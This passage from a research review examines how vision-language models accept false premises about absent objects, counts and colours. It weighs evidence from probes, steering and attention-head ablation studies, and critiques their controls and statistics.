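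A further test suggests that the neurons respond to whether a word makes the question's claim false, not to whether the thing it names is missing. Kim and colleagues showed an empty clothes hanger and asked whether the object is used for hanging clothes. The correct answer is "yes" although the picture contains no clothes, and the classifier for LLaVA-1.5 got 90% of such questions right. They count this as a success, but their method answers "yes" only when the classifier flags no word as absent, so the classifier must not have flagged "clothes".

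Kim and colleagues' questions mention absent things but don't always presuppose them. For example, "Is the woman wearing a denim dress?" presupposes a woman but leaves open whether there is a dress. "What colour is the chair?" presupposes a chair and can't be answered yes or no. We can't tell from their results whether the same neurons would respond to this question if the chair were absent.

### False premises about film clips

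*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing presupposition. It tests models that take video, sound and text on 500 film clips of one to five minutes. One question asks what colour dress a woman in the doorway is wearing when a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in "a maroon polo shirt". The misleading version changes only "maroon" to "blue". Each question has four ordinary answers and two further options, one stating that a visual detail in the question is incorrect and the other that an audio detail is.

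Few of these premises involve an absent object like the chair in our example. About three quarters of the visual ones change a person's action, identity, appearance or position, and only 27 of the 500 replace one type of object with another. The woman's dress is also red regardless of what the man is wearing, so a model that picks "red" may have noticed the mistake about his clothes and ignored it because it doesn't affect the answer.

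To check this, Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the visual description in the question was accurate. The table gives the results for visual details. The direct check score averages accuracy on true and false descriptions. Guessing would score 50% on both the direct check and the probe.

| Model | Correct answer, true premise | Rejects false premise | Direct check | Linear probe |
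|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0% | 6.8% | 54.4% | 79.0% |
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% | 54.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 16.0% | 50.6% | 77.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% | 9.0% | 50.1% | 78.7% |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8% | 9.0% | 52.8% | 76.7% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 16.2% | 53.9% | 80.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0% | 13.8% | 51.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 72.8% | 60.6% | 79.8% |
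| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% | not tested | not tested |

Seven models rejected at most 16.2% of the false premises. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more, but also did worse on true premises, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to over-rejection. Over-rejection alone can't explain Gemini's high rejection rate on false premises. It rejected 94% of them, but at most 50% of the true ones, even if all its errors on true premises were rejections. Qwen3-Omni's result is less stable, since its rejection rate on false visual premises fell from 72.8% to 43.5% when Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options.

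Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the probes that the models encode the mismatch but fail to act on it, which they call a "representation–action gap". The direct check complicates this conclusion. A model that encoded the mismatch about the maroon shirt and only failed to mention it should label the description inaccurate when asked, but most of the models barely did better than chance. So if their hidden states encode the mismatch, they do so in a form that even a direct question doesn't elicit.

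The probes may instead be detecting the wording of the questions. A language model wrote the false details, and a classifier that used only the words of the question could tell misleading questions from ordinary ones with 73.4% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed from the hidden states the information that helped predict a numerical summary of the question's wording. The table shows the probe results after this removal. Apart from Baichuan's, they are only three to seven points above the word-based classifier. For false details about sounds, several models' probes did worse than that classifier.

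Baichuan's 99.8% suggests the removal may be incomplete. Its probe worked best in the second layer, where the model has done little processing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the raw output of the video and audio encoders, but the true and false versions of a question come with the same clip, so the encoders' output can't separate them. An unnoticed difference between the two sets of inputs seems a more likely cause, and if the procedure missed it in one model, it may have missed something in the others. Probing the same models' hidden states without the clip would show how much of the signal comes from the question. Nguyen and colleagues say the remaining signal might partly reflect how plausible the question sounds, and they propose a better text-only classifier as a control.

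They also used a probe to adjust the output, raising the scores of the two rejection options whenever the probe classified a premise as false. The average of accuracy on true and false premises rose by 15.0 points, or by 9.9 points when they limited the loss on true premises to three points. They take this as evidence that the signal is usable. They can use it themselves, but any classifier that does better than chance could improve the answers this way, including one given only the question. The test doesn't show that the model's own later layers use the signal, whereas zeroing the neurons in LLaVA-1.5 did show this to a small extent.

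The ranking of the options gives better evidence. If a model had clearly detected a mismatch and then chosen the most helpful answer, we would expect the correct rejection option to come a close second. Among the seven models that rarely rejected premises, it came second on 25.8% of false visual premises, compared with 16.7% for a random order. The mismatch, or the odd wording, therefore affects the output, but only weakly.

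All eight open models rejected false visual premises more often when the prompt warned that the premise might be incorrect. Qwen2.5-Omni's rejection rate rose the most, from 16.0% to 40.8%, but its accuracy on true premises fell by six points. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that changing the prompt does little to reduce the gap, although most of the other gains were small.

### Chest X-rays with the wrong report

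Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) argue in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* that such models have no hidden correct answer. They gave four VLMs a chest X-ray and a written report, and asked whether the image supports the report, contradicts it or is inconclusive. The condition closest to our absent chair pairs a normal X-ray with a report that describes an abnormality, though the report asserts the abnormality rather than presupposing it.

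No model answered "contradicts" for any of the mismatched pairs. Eldagla and colleagues use three tests to determine whether the models detect the conflict but conceal it, or fail to resolve it.

1. *Linear probes.* Probes on the hidden state of the last word separated matched from mismatched pairs with an AUC of 0.638 to 0.654. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen mismatched pair a higher score than a randomly chosen matched one, so guessing gives 0.5. A medical version of CLIP reached 0.531 in one comparison and 0.595 in another.
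2. *Steering.* They subtracted the average hidden state for matched pairs from the average for mismatched pairs and added the difference to the activations of one model, InternVL2-8B, while it wrote its reply. If the model were holding back a contradiction, pushing it in this direction might release it. At every strength they tried, "contradicts" stayed at 0%. "Inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.
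3. *Forced choice.* They removed "inconclusive" from InternVL2-8B's options. It then answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of normal X-rays with an abnormal report, compared with 1.3% of correctly matched pairs, and for none of the other mismatches.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the mismatch registers as uncertainty. The probes are weak support for this, and they may not show any detection at all. There are 257 normal and 481 abnormal X-rays among the mismatched pairs, which together make 738, exactly the number of matched pairs. If the matched pairs use the same X-rays, as these numbers suggest, the reports are distributed like this:

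| | Normal report | Abnormal report |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 257 | 481 |
| Mismatched pairs | 481 | 257 |

A normal report is therefore more common among the mismatched pairs. A probe that ignored the X-ray and called every pair with a normal report mismatched would be right about 65.2% of the mismatched pairs and wrong about 34.8% of the matched ones. For a two-way decision like this,

AUC = ½ × (1 + 0.652 − 0.348) = 0.652

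This is almost exactly what the four probes achieved. They may only have detected whether the report describes an abnormality. The comparison with CLIP doesn't rule this out, because CLIP's score measures how well the image and report match and was not trained to exploit the imbalance. Eldagla and colleagues plan a text-only test in future work. Using equal numbers of normal and abnormal X-rays would also remove the problem.

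The same imbalance affects the steering test. The added direction would point partly from abnormal reports to normal ones, and there is no reason that should make a model contradict anything. The rise in "inconclusive" replies may also amount to only five, since the published percentages fit a sample of 59.

Other results are hard to explain by uncertainty. An unsure model should spread its probability over more possible words, but Eldagla and colleagues found that this spread did not distinguish matched from mismatched pairs. Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for more than 99% of the mismatches. The models may simply have been unable to read the X-rays, rather than concealing a contradiction or being in doubt. Eldagla and colleagues did not test them on an obvious mismatch, such as a chest X-ray with a report about a broken leg, so we don't know whether these models would ever answer "contradicts".

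Many replies were also unusable because they did not follow the answer format, including 61% to 79% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies to the mismatched pairs, depending on the condition, and 26% to 51% of the 13B version's. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the steering and forced-choice results come from only one of them. Chest X-rays are a demanding test for general-purpose models, whereas the presence of an object in ordinary photographs can be easy to decode. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazards on construction sites, reports probes on Qwen2.5-VL that detected workers and excavators with AUCs above 0.99. Probes for how close the two were to each other did worse, with an AUC of at most 0.823.

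### Where to look for the signal

A probe may also perform poorly because it was applied at the wrong position in the input. Nguyen and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both probed the last position, where the model is about to answer, while Kim and colleagues looked at the word for the absent object. A study of question order shows that this difference could matter.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, compared prompts that put the image first with prompts that put the question first. In most VLMs, each position can draw only on what comes before it, so the question can change the hidden states of the image patches only if it comes first. Abhinandan and colleagues found that when the question came first, the patches of Qwen3-VL-8B shifted toward concepts from the question.

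They then cut the direct connection from the answer position to one part of the input at a time, and measured the change in accuracy on 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions:

| Connection cut | Image first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the question | −5.6 points | +0.4 points |
| From the answer to the image | 0.0 points | −9.6 points |
| From the answer to random text | −0.8 points | +0.4 points |

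When the image comes before the question, the answer position apparently doesn't need to read the image directly, probably because the words of the question have already collected the relevant visual information and the answer position reads it from them. In the kitchen example, a sign that the chair is missing would then arise at the word "chair" and have to travel from there to the answer, and it could weaken on the way. In most of Nguyen and colleagues' models, the accuracy of a probe at the answer position fell by six to nine points between its best layer and the last one. Eldagla and colleagues probed the second-to-last layer. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues* also found that probes at the answer position could hardly identify the closer object, although the information was more consistently available in the objects' hidden states.

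Question order could also help explain how a presupposition misleads a model. When the image comes first, the words "the chair" cannot alter how the model encodes the stool, so the error must arise later. If the same model accepted more false premises when the question came first, the words might have changed how it encodes the image. This test would need true-premise controls, because putting the question first lowered accuracy in four of the five models that Abhinandan and colleagues tested, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to everything.

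### Telling acceptance from doubt

Suppose a tester has a probe for absence that works at the word "chair" and that wording alone cannot explain. Three accounts of the answer "brown" then lead to different expectations:

| What happened | Probability of "no" to "Is there a chair?" | Probe's score for absence when the model answers "brown" |
|---|---|---|
| The model registered the absence and went along | Close to 1 | As high as when the model rejects the chair |
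| The model was unsure | Intermediate | Between the scores for present and absent chairs |
| The model took the stool for a chair | Close to 0 | Like the score for a picture with a chair |

The tester should look at the probe's scores for individual images, since a middling average could come from a mix of high and low scores. The tester should also train the probe only on direct questions and keep the presupposing ones for the test. Otherwise the probe may learn to predict the model's reply rather than whether the object is present.

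Even a high score for absence wouldn't show that the signal can influence the answer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) proposes to test this by taking internal states from a case the model answered correctly and inserting them into a corresponding case it got wrong. *From Perception to Integration* adds a control in which the inserted states come from an unrelated case, since any replacement might disturb the answer. For the chair, a tester could insert the state at the word "chair" from a run in which the model rejected the premise. If the model then rejects the chair in the kitchen but still accepts chairs that are there, the signal was missing or too weak before. If nothing changes, either the later layers don't use the signal or the tester moved the wrong state. Ablating attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another, can help determine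 which.

Sometimes the written reply makes a probe unnecessary. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that there was no licence plate and then gave the plate's position, an error that Wang and colleagues attributed to a failure to treat the absence as a reason to stop. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied something similar on a larger scale, asking five VLMs questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures that show several cars. Such questions falsely presuppose that there is only one candidate. They counted how often the models gave a single answer even though more than one car fitted the question.

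| Model | Plain question | Told to list the candidates first | Told to inspect, judge and then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

The paper's abstract states that models which correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95% of the time, but those rates come from the plain question, before the models had listed anything. When the models listed the candidates first, the rates ranged from 10% to 85%, so in many replies a model still described several cars and then gave the colour of one.

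The third column includes visual marks on the candidates, which give the models better access to the evidence, but for four of the models the marks made little difference without the instructions. With the instructions, the models still answered at least 99% of the questions about a single car correctly, so the instructions did not make them needlessly cautious.

These results show that a model can state the relevant evidence and still give an answer that doesn't take it into account. Such an answer isn't necessarily wrong, because a user who asks about "the car" probably means the most prominent one. Describing an absent chair is harder to justify. If a model lists a table, a stool and a window and then describes a brown chair, the description may refer to the stool. But if it listed only the table and the window, the list shows that it had found nothing the user could have meant.

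## Attention heads that copy the question's claim

Researchers can also disable parts of a model and test whether it stops accepting a false premise. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts that overstate how many objects a picture contains. If a picture shows three waterlilies, "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" presupposes a fourth. The picture does contain the other three, and the obvious correction is to say that there are only three.

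Rudman and colleagues took their pictures from CountBench, a collection of 491 images with known numbers of objects. They tested three models with about seven billion parameters: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. For a picture with N waterlilies, the procedure was:

1. Ask "How many waterlilies are there in the image?" and keep the picture only if the model answers N.
2. Tell the model to "Describe the N + k waterlilies in the image", with k from 1 to 5.
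3. Find the first number in the reply that the model doesn't negate, and compare it with N and N + k.

Because of the first step, every reply that repeats the false number is a reversal, since the model had counted correctly when asked directly.

When an image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They still repeated the prompt's false number in roughly 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, the repetition rate rose toward 80–90%, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered. In another test with much larger overstatements, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

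The models also invented details to fit the number in the question, which would not be necessary just to let a user's mistake pass. Qwen2-VL described three pairs of leggings, each with its own colour or pattern, in a picture with two. It described 52 wine glasses arranged in 13 rows and 4 columns in a picture with only two glasses.

Loftus's students who had read about "the twelve demonstrators" mostly shifted their estimates only part of the way from the true number, eight, toward twelve. The VLMs, by contrast, rarely gave a number in between. Only 5% to 12% of their replies matched neither the true number nor the false one, and some of those contained no number.

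### Confidence and the false number

Rudman and colleagues suspected that the models followed the prompt when they were unsure of the count. They measured how much probability each model gave to the true number and its neighbours when asked "How many?" With up to four objects, the models put most of the probability on the true number, but from five upward they gave more of it to neighbouring numbers.

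Across individual replies, the correlation between these probabilities and repeating the false number was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. The positive sign makes sense if the probability is the one the model assigned to the false number, but the paper doesn't specify this. Squaring the correlations shows that the probabilities account for 21%, 14% and 1% of the variation in repetition. Even these figures may overstate the effect of confidence, because both the probabilities and the rate of repetition change with the number of objects. Comparing pictures with the same number of objects would be more informative.

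The first step also doesn't remove lucky guesses. The models counted seven objects correctly in only 48–56% of pictures, so some pictures probably qualified for the test because a model guessed correctly.

Relying more on the prompt when the count is uncertain can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears "the nine cats" and can't tell whether there are eight or nine should calculate

odds(nine : eight) = P(nine | image) / P(eight | image) × P(user writes "nine" | nine) / P(user writes "nine" | eight)

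Suppose users give the right number 90% of the time and one too many 5% of the time, so the second ratio is 18. If the image alone makes eight 60% likely and nine 30% likely, the odds for nine are 0.5 × 18 = 9, and the listener should believe the user who says nine. With three waterlilies, the image might make three 98% likely and four 1% likely. The odds for four are then about 0.18, and the listener should correct the user. The models responded to small overstatements in a similar way, but this reasoning can't justify describing fifty-nine cats when there are nine.

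### Averaging out an attention head

An attention head carries information between positions in the input. At each position t, it gives a weight A(t, j) to every position j up to and including t. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the vectors v(j) that it computes from those positions:

output(t) = sum of A(t, j) × v(j) over all j ≤ t

When a model is about to write a number, an attention head that attends mostly to the "4" in the prompt can copy that number into the answer.

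To disable a head, Rudman and colleagues used *mean ablation*. They replaced the head's output at every position with its average over all T positions in the input:

average output = (1/T) × sum of output(t) over all t

The head still contributes to the computation, but its contribution is the same everywhere and no longer carries information about any particular word or image patch.

They disabled the heads one at a time and ranked them by how often the reply switched from the false number to the true one. The best single head achieved this in 49% of cases for LLaVA-OneVision, 39% for Qwen2-VL and 31% for Janus-Pro. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads together:

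| Heads disabled | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 38.9% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 73.7% | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 3.4% | 77.9% |

Qwen2-VL's success rate collapsed when Rudman and colleagues disabled ten heads. They attribute this to interference with the model's ability to generate text, so they disabled three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly selected heads from the same layers. The next table averages results over all five overstatements, and its last column gives accuracy on "How many?"

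| Model | Heads disabled | False number | True number | Neither | Direct question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 42.6% | 45.7% | 11.7% | 76.9% |
| | Random | 37.8% | 48.5% | 13.7% | 77.3% |
| | Selected | 1.4% | 77.8% | 20.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 56.5% | 37.7% | 5.8% | 78.5% |
| | Random | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.4% | 78.7% |
| | Selected | 3.2% | 70.7% | 26.1% | 79.3% |
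| Janus-Pro | None | 64.1% | 30.5% | 5.4% | 80.3% |
| | Random | 58.3% | 34.0% | 7.7% | 80.0% |
| | Selected | 10.2% | 70.9% | 18.9% | 79.4% |

Disabling the selected heads nearly eliminated the false number, while disabling random heads made a difference of only two to six points. The models could still count when asked directly. The prompt's wording therefore affects the answer causally through these heads, and the correct count can often be recovered by disabling them.

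Not every repaired reply became correct. For Qwen2-VL, for example, replies that gave neither number rose from about 6% to 26%. Some of these may describe the objects without counting them, which is harmless, but the published figures don't separate them from replies that gave a third number.

The format of the numbers in Janus-Pro's replies is further evidence of copying. The prompts always used digits. Before the ablation, 44% of the replies also used a digit, and almost all of those were wrong. After the ablation, only 3% of replies used a digit.

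### Side effects and the missing control

The ablation mostly didn't affect performance on existence questions and general tasks. Accuracy on POPE stayed at 89.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point for the other two models. On MM-Vet, a broader test of visual skills, no score changed by more than two points. Rudman and colleagues also asked the models to repeat a sentence about an object if that object was in the image. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 96%, and the others' stayed the same, so the ablation hadn't removed their general ability to copy text.

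The ablation may have removed the models' ability to use a number in the prompt, whether true or false. A true-premise control would pair the prompt "Describe the three waterlilies" with a picture of three and compare the number of correct replies before and after the ablation. The study reports only how probable the true number was as a word or a digit. For Qwen2-VL, the probability of the word fell by 32.6% and that of the digit rose by 13.6%. For LLaVA-OneVision, the probability of the word fell by 18%. The ablation therefore also affected responses to true premises, though it may only have changed how the models phrased their replies.

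Many of the selected heads are in the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt. Disabling them might make it hard for the model to read the "4", so that it relies on the picture instead. That would still show that the wording affects the answer through these heads, but not that the heads control whether the model relies on the text or the image.

After the ablation, the models paid more attention to the image while writing their replies. At the layer with the largest change, the share of attention on image patches rose by 12 percentage points for LLaVA-OneVision, 5 for Qwen2-VL and 4 for Janus-Pro. This increase may have caused the better answers, or it may only have resulted from losing the text as a source. Similarly, *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that false claims in a prompt lowered attention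 to a video. The drop was about three times as large in models trained to follow instructions as in their base versions, but this evidence is also only correlational.

### Shared heads and false colours

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both use the Qwen2 language model but have different vision encoders. They share their two highest-ranked heads and five of their top ten. Janus-Pro is built on a different language model and has its own set. Rudman and colleagues infer that the copying comes mainly from the language model rather than from the parts that process images.

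The overlap is unlikely to be chance. Of the 28 heads in Qwen2's first layer, seven are in LLaVA-OneVision's top ten, five are in Qwen2-VL's, and four are in both. If the two models' heads in that layer were unrelated, we would expect 1.25 in common, and four or more would occur less than 1% of the time. But both models were trained on images and text, which could have given the same heads a new role in each. Testing Qwen2 alone with a written description of three waterlilies and a request to describe four would help to settle whether the heads had this role before that training. Janus-Pro's best head attends almost entirely to image patches, which is hard to reconcile with simple copying from the prompt.

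The same heads turned out to matter for colours. Rudman and colleagues asked the models to describe, for example, "the purple banana" in a picture of a yellow one. They disabled the heads they had already selected for counting:

| Model | Repeats the false colour | Gives the true colour |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.0% → 4.8% | 1.0% → 79.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.7% → 20.3% | 20.3% → 70.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 85.2% → 44.6% | 14.8% → 45.1% |

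This transfer is important because Rudman and colleagues don't mention setting aside any counting pictures to test the chosen heads. The colour task tests them on new pictures and a new kind of false claim, but without a random-head control.

The colour results also show that a model can follow the prompt without having low confidence. LLaVA-OneVision repeated nearly every false colour, although colours are usually easy to recognise. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), a study with some of the same authors, found that five other VLMs correctly named the colours in pictures from this collection at least 86% of the time.

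### How strong the ablation evidence is

An ablation can have a large effect and still be misleading. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an error in existing ablation code for GPT-2, a small text-only model. The code zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all its heads together. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057) with those of correctly disabling single heads, and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

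Huang then selected five heads that mattered for copying a word, four of them in the first two layers. On new examples, disabling them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41, far more than disabling random heads did. But it also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to sums by about 0.27, and the difference between the tasks wasn't statistically reliable. Heads that matter for copying may therefore serve other purposes. The VLM study has better evidence that its heads are specific to copying, because accuracy on direct counting questions hardly fell.

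The number of random draws also matters, and Rudman and colleagues don't state how many they made. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. When they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, the effect of single random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 on a scale of probability differences, so a single draw could make almost any selected set look special or ordinary. When they instead stopped the heads from attending to the image, which is closer to an ablation, random sets had an average effect near zero. A lucky draw therefore probably doesn't explain the gap of more than 35 points in the counting study, but many draws would have ruled it out more firmly.

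### Heads that respond to absent objects

Nobody seems to have repeated the counting experiment independently, but researchers have looked for similar heads using other false premises. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) had already located heads in text-only models that contributed to errors on questions with false premises, and reduced those heads' influence around the false words. The closest study for VLMs is *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used questions that presuppose an object the image lacks and paired each with a neutral question about the same image.

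For each question, Jiang and colleagues compared the probabilities of a false one-word answer and a correct one:

L = log P(false answer) − log P(correct answer)

They then replaced one head's activation with its activation from the neutral question and measured how far L fell. If L fell from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the head scored +0.5, meaning it had been pushing the model toward the false answer. If L rose, the head had been pushing the model away from that answer. They found both kinds of heads in all five models, mostly in middle and late layers. The heads that pushed toward the false answer had more influence in total and were more widely spread, while the influence against it was concentrated in fewer heads.

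To test the heads during normal generation, they set the outputs of the driving heads to zero. The table gives the share of replies that followed the false premise, before and after:

| Model | Absent object | False attribute | False relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 22.5% | 55.4% → 48.4% | 56.9% → 47.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 25.9% | 55.7% → 44.3% | 58.8% → 55.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 22.4% | 65.4% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 47.7% |
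| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 42.9% | 84.9% → 59.1% | 80.3% → 62.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 66.1% | 94.3% → 77.4% | 92.5% → 79.5% |

Disabling random heads changed the rates little, averaged over five draws, while disabling the resisting heads raised them. These results support the view that premises about absent objects also affect the answer through particular heads. Like the visual-absence neurons in LLaVA-1.5, the resisting heads are also evidence that a signal against the false premise has some influence on the answer.

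However, the effects are much smaller than in the counting study. Disabling the driving heads removed 15% to 49% of the errors about absent objects, whereas the selected heads in the counting study accounted for 84% to 97% of the false numbers. The models, questions and methods all differ. For instance, Jiang and colleagues avoided mean replacement because it made their models' output unstable. We therefore can't attribute this gap to the type of premise alone.

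The driving heads also seem to help the models answer neutral questions. Jiang and colleagues built a version that disables these heads only when a linear probe detects a conflict between question and image, but accuracy on the neutral questions still fell by almost five points for InternVL3 and more than six for LLaVA.

The two studies also identified heads in different layers, which may reflect successive stages of processing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a text-only model registers a user's opinion in earlier layers than those in which it retrieves its answer. Heads in the first layers of a VLM might likewise process the false claim, and later heads might affect whether the answer follows it. *Counting Circuits* (2026) found that the heads most important for counting in Qwen3-VL are mainly in the middle layers and attend to the image.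 If Qwen2-VL works similarly, that would help explain why it could still count without two heads in the first layer and one in the twelfth.

### From a fourth waterlily to a missing chair

The model can recover the true count because the picture, like the question, supplies a number. If the model stops copying "four", it can write "three". Lietzow and colleagues found something similar with pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, a model that had answered "red" usually switched to "blue", the colour in the picture, after they disabled a small set of heads.

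If a kitchen has no chair, the correct reply to "What colour is the chair?" rejects the premise. A model that has merely stopped copying the word "chair" might instead describe the stool or produce something irrelevant. The driving heads in the study by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence for such cases, but the researchers found them by comparing a false answer with a correct one-word answer, so their method also relied on questions that have such an answer. A direct test would disable the heads and count how often the model replies that there is no chair. It would include true-premise controls to check that the model doesn't also deny visible chairs.

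Recovery also depends on whether the model can interpret the image. In a study of mismatched chest X-rays, Eldagla and colleagues swapped image-patch activations between matching and mismatched cases. This changed the measured mismatch signal by at most 0.015 on a probability scale. If a model can't interpret an X-ray, it may have no correct reading for an ablation to recover.

The studies by Rudman and colleagues, Lietzow and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all used models with ten billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may have different heads, or may spread the same function across so many heads that disabling ten makes little difference. Outside researchers can't disable heads in closed models, but they can give those models questions that overstate the number of objects and see whether the change at about five objects persists.

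When a model reasons in writing, a false premise can carry over from one step to the next, as Wang and colleagues observed. Once the model has written "the four waterlilies" in its reasoning, its final answer can copy the number from there as well as from the prompt. An ablation would have to be tested over all of the written reasoning, since a head that matters for reading the user's number may not matter for reading the model's own.

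## Use of the questions in testing and training

Disabling attention heads helps researchers study a model, but developers who want to change its replies to users normally train it on examples. Questions about absent objects have served as both tests and training data, and they were in use before today's VLMs existed.

### From question relevance to HaloQuest

In 2016, a typical system for answering questions about images chose from a fixed list of answers and had no way to reject a question. Asked for the capital of Argentina, it might answer "fire hydrant". Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Question Relevance in VQA*, tried to detect such questions before the system answered them. They paired 1,500 images with random questions from a large collection and asked three crowdworkers whether each question applied to its image. The question did not apply in 79% of the 10,793 pairs.

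The best detector tested generated its own question about the image and compared it with the user's. Its accuracy, averaged over questions that applied to the image and questions that didn't, was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors that relied on the answering system's uncertainty reached at most 64%, so uncertainty about the answer was a poor sign of a false premise. Pairing questions with images at random mostly produces questions about unrelated objects, which are the easiest for modern VLMs to reject.

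Ray and colleagues also asked people to compare a system that always answered with one that declined when the detector flagged a question. People preferred the second system in 65.8% of comparisons and the first in 1.6%, but four out of five questions in this study were irrelevant to the image. The second system replied to flagged questions only by saying that they didn't seem meaningful. As a next step, Ray and colleagues suggested a reply such as "There is no woman", which we have called premise rejection.

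Eight years later, questions of this kind were still rare. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing collections had an answer such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". They used ChatGPT to produce 29,500 more. ChatGPT listed objects that an image's caption didn't mention, then reworded a template question about each one. Human raters judged 92% of a sample valid, compared with about half when ChatGPT wrote the questions in a single step. The benchmark is unrelated to a 2021 text corpus also called NOPE.

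Lovenia and colleagues tested ten models on questions whose answer is "none" or a similar word, and all scored below 10%. These scores exaggerate the failure because a reply had to match the expected answer exactly. The researchers acknowledge that "There is no spoon in the picture" would score zero if the expected answer was "Nowhere". A looser rule, which accepted any word from a list of negative answers, raised the best score from 9.5% to 17.9%, but that sentence would still score zero.

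The models did better on questions that begin "How many" or "Who" than on questions about colours and places. Lovenia and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of usual answers. A simpler explanation for the counting questions is that "zero" is an ordinary answer to "How many?", so a model can give it without rejecting the question's premise.

In *HaloQuest*, Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of exact matching by having people and a language model judge whether each reply agreed with the correct answer. HaloQuest has 7,748 questions about real and computer-generated images, and 3,002 of them have false premises. According to the human raters, LLaVA-13B handled 2% of the false premises in the test set correctly, InstructBLIP-12B 28%, GPT-4o 69% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 80%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw only images without people. Both did worse on difficult questions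 about visible details than on false premises, scoring 58% and 57% respectively.

### Training without false premises

The rarity of such questions matters for training too. Suppose that a share π of a model's training questions presuppose an absent object, and that the model learns to give each type of reply the probability it has in the training data. By Bayes' rule, its odds of rejecting a premise would be

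odds(reject) = π / (1 − π) × P(image | object absent) / P(image | object present)

If π is 0.4%, the first factor is 1/249, so the image would have to be 249 times as likely without the object as with it before rejection became the more probable reply. An empty floor might be evidence of that strength against a chair, but a low stool that resembles a chair would not be. If π were 13%, the share in the sample of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, a ratio of about 7 would be enough. If π is zero, no image is sufficient, because accepting the premise was correct in every training example. Real training is more complicated, since a model also learns from captions and conversations, but the formula shows how a model with good vision could learn from accurate data to accept premises.

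*Describe, Don't Ask* applies this argument to a training set of 6,241 image regions, each paired with a question about something present in it. Several methods use this set to improve a model's perception of detail. The model answers from the full image, a copy of it evaluates the same answer from an enlarged crop, and training moves the model's word probabilities toward the copy's. The paper keeps the images and crops but replaces the questions with eleven fixed caption prompts, such as those for a general description, a count or the text in the region. None of the prompts names a particular object.

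The paper uses a few pictures to show how the models handle false premises. The questions mention a bicycle where there is a scooter, a real dog where there is a figurine, and oranges where there are strawberries. Three models trained on questions described the absent object, while the caption-trained model named what was there and rejected the premise. The paper gives only these examples and no rejection rate, so its conclusion that the model can "reliably reject false premises" is too strong.

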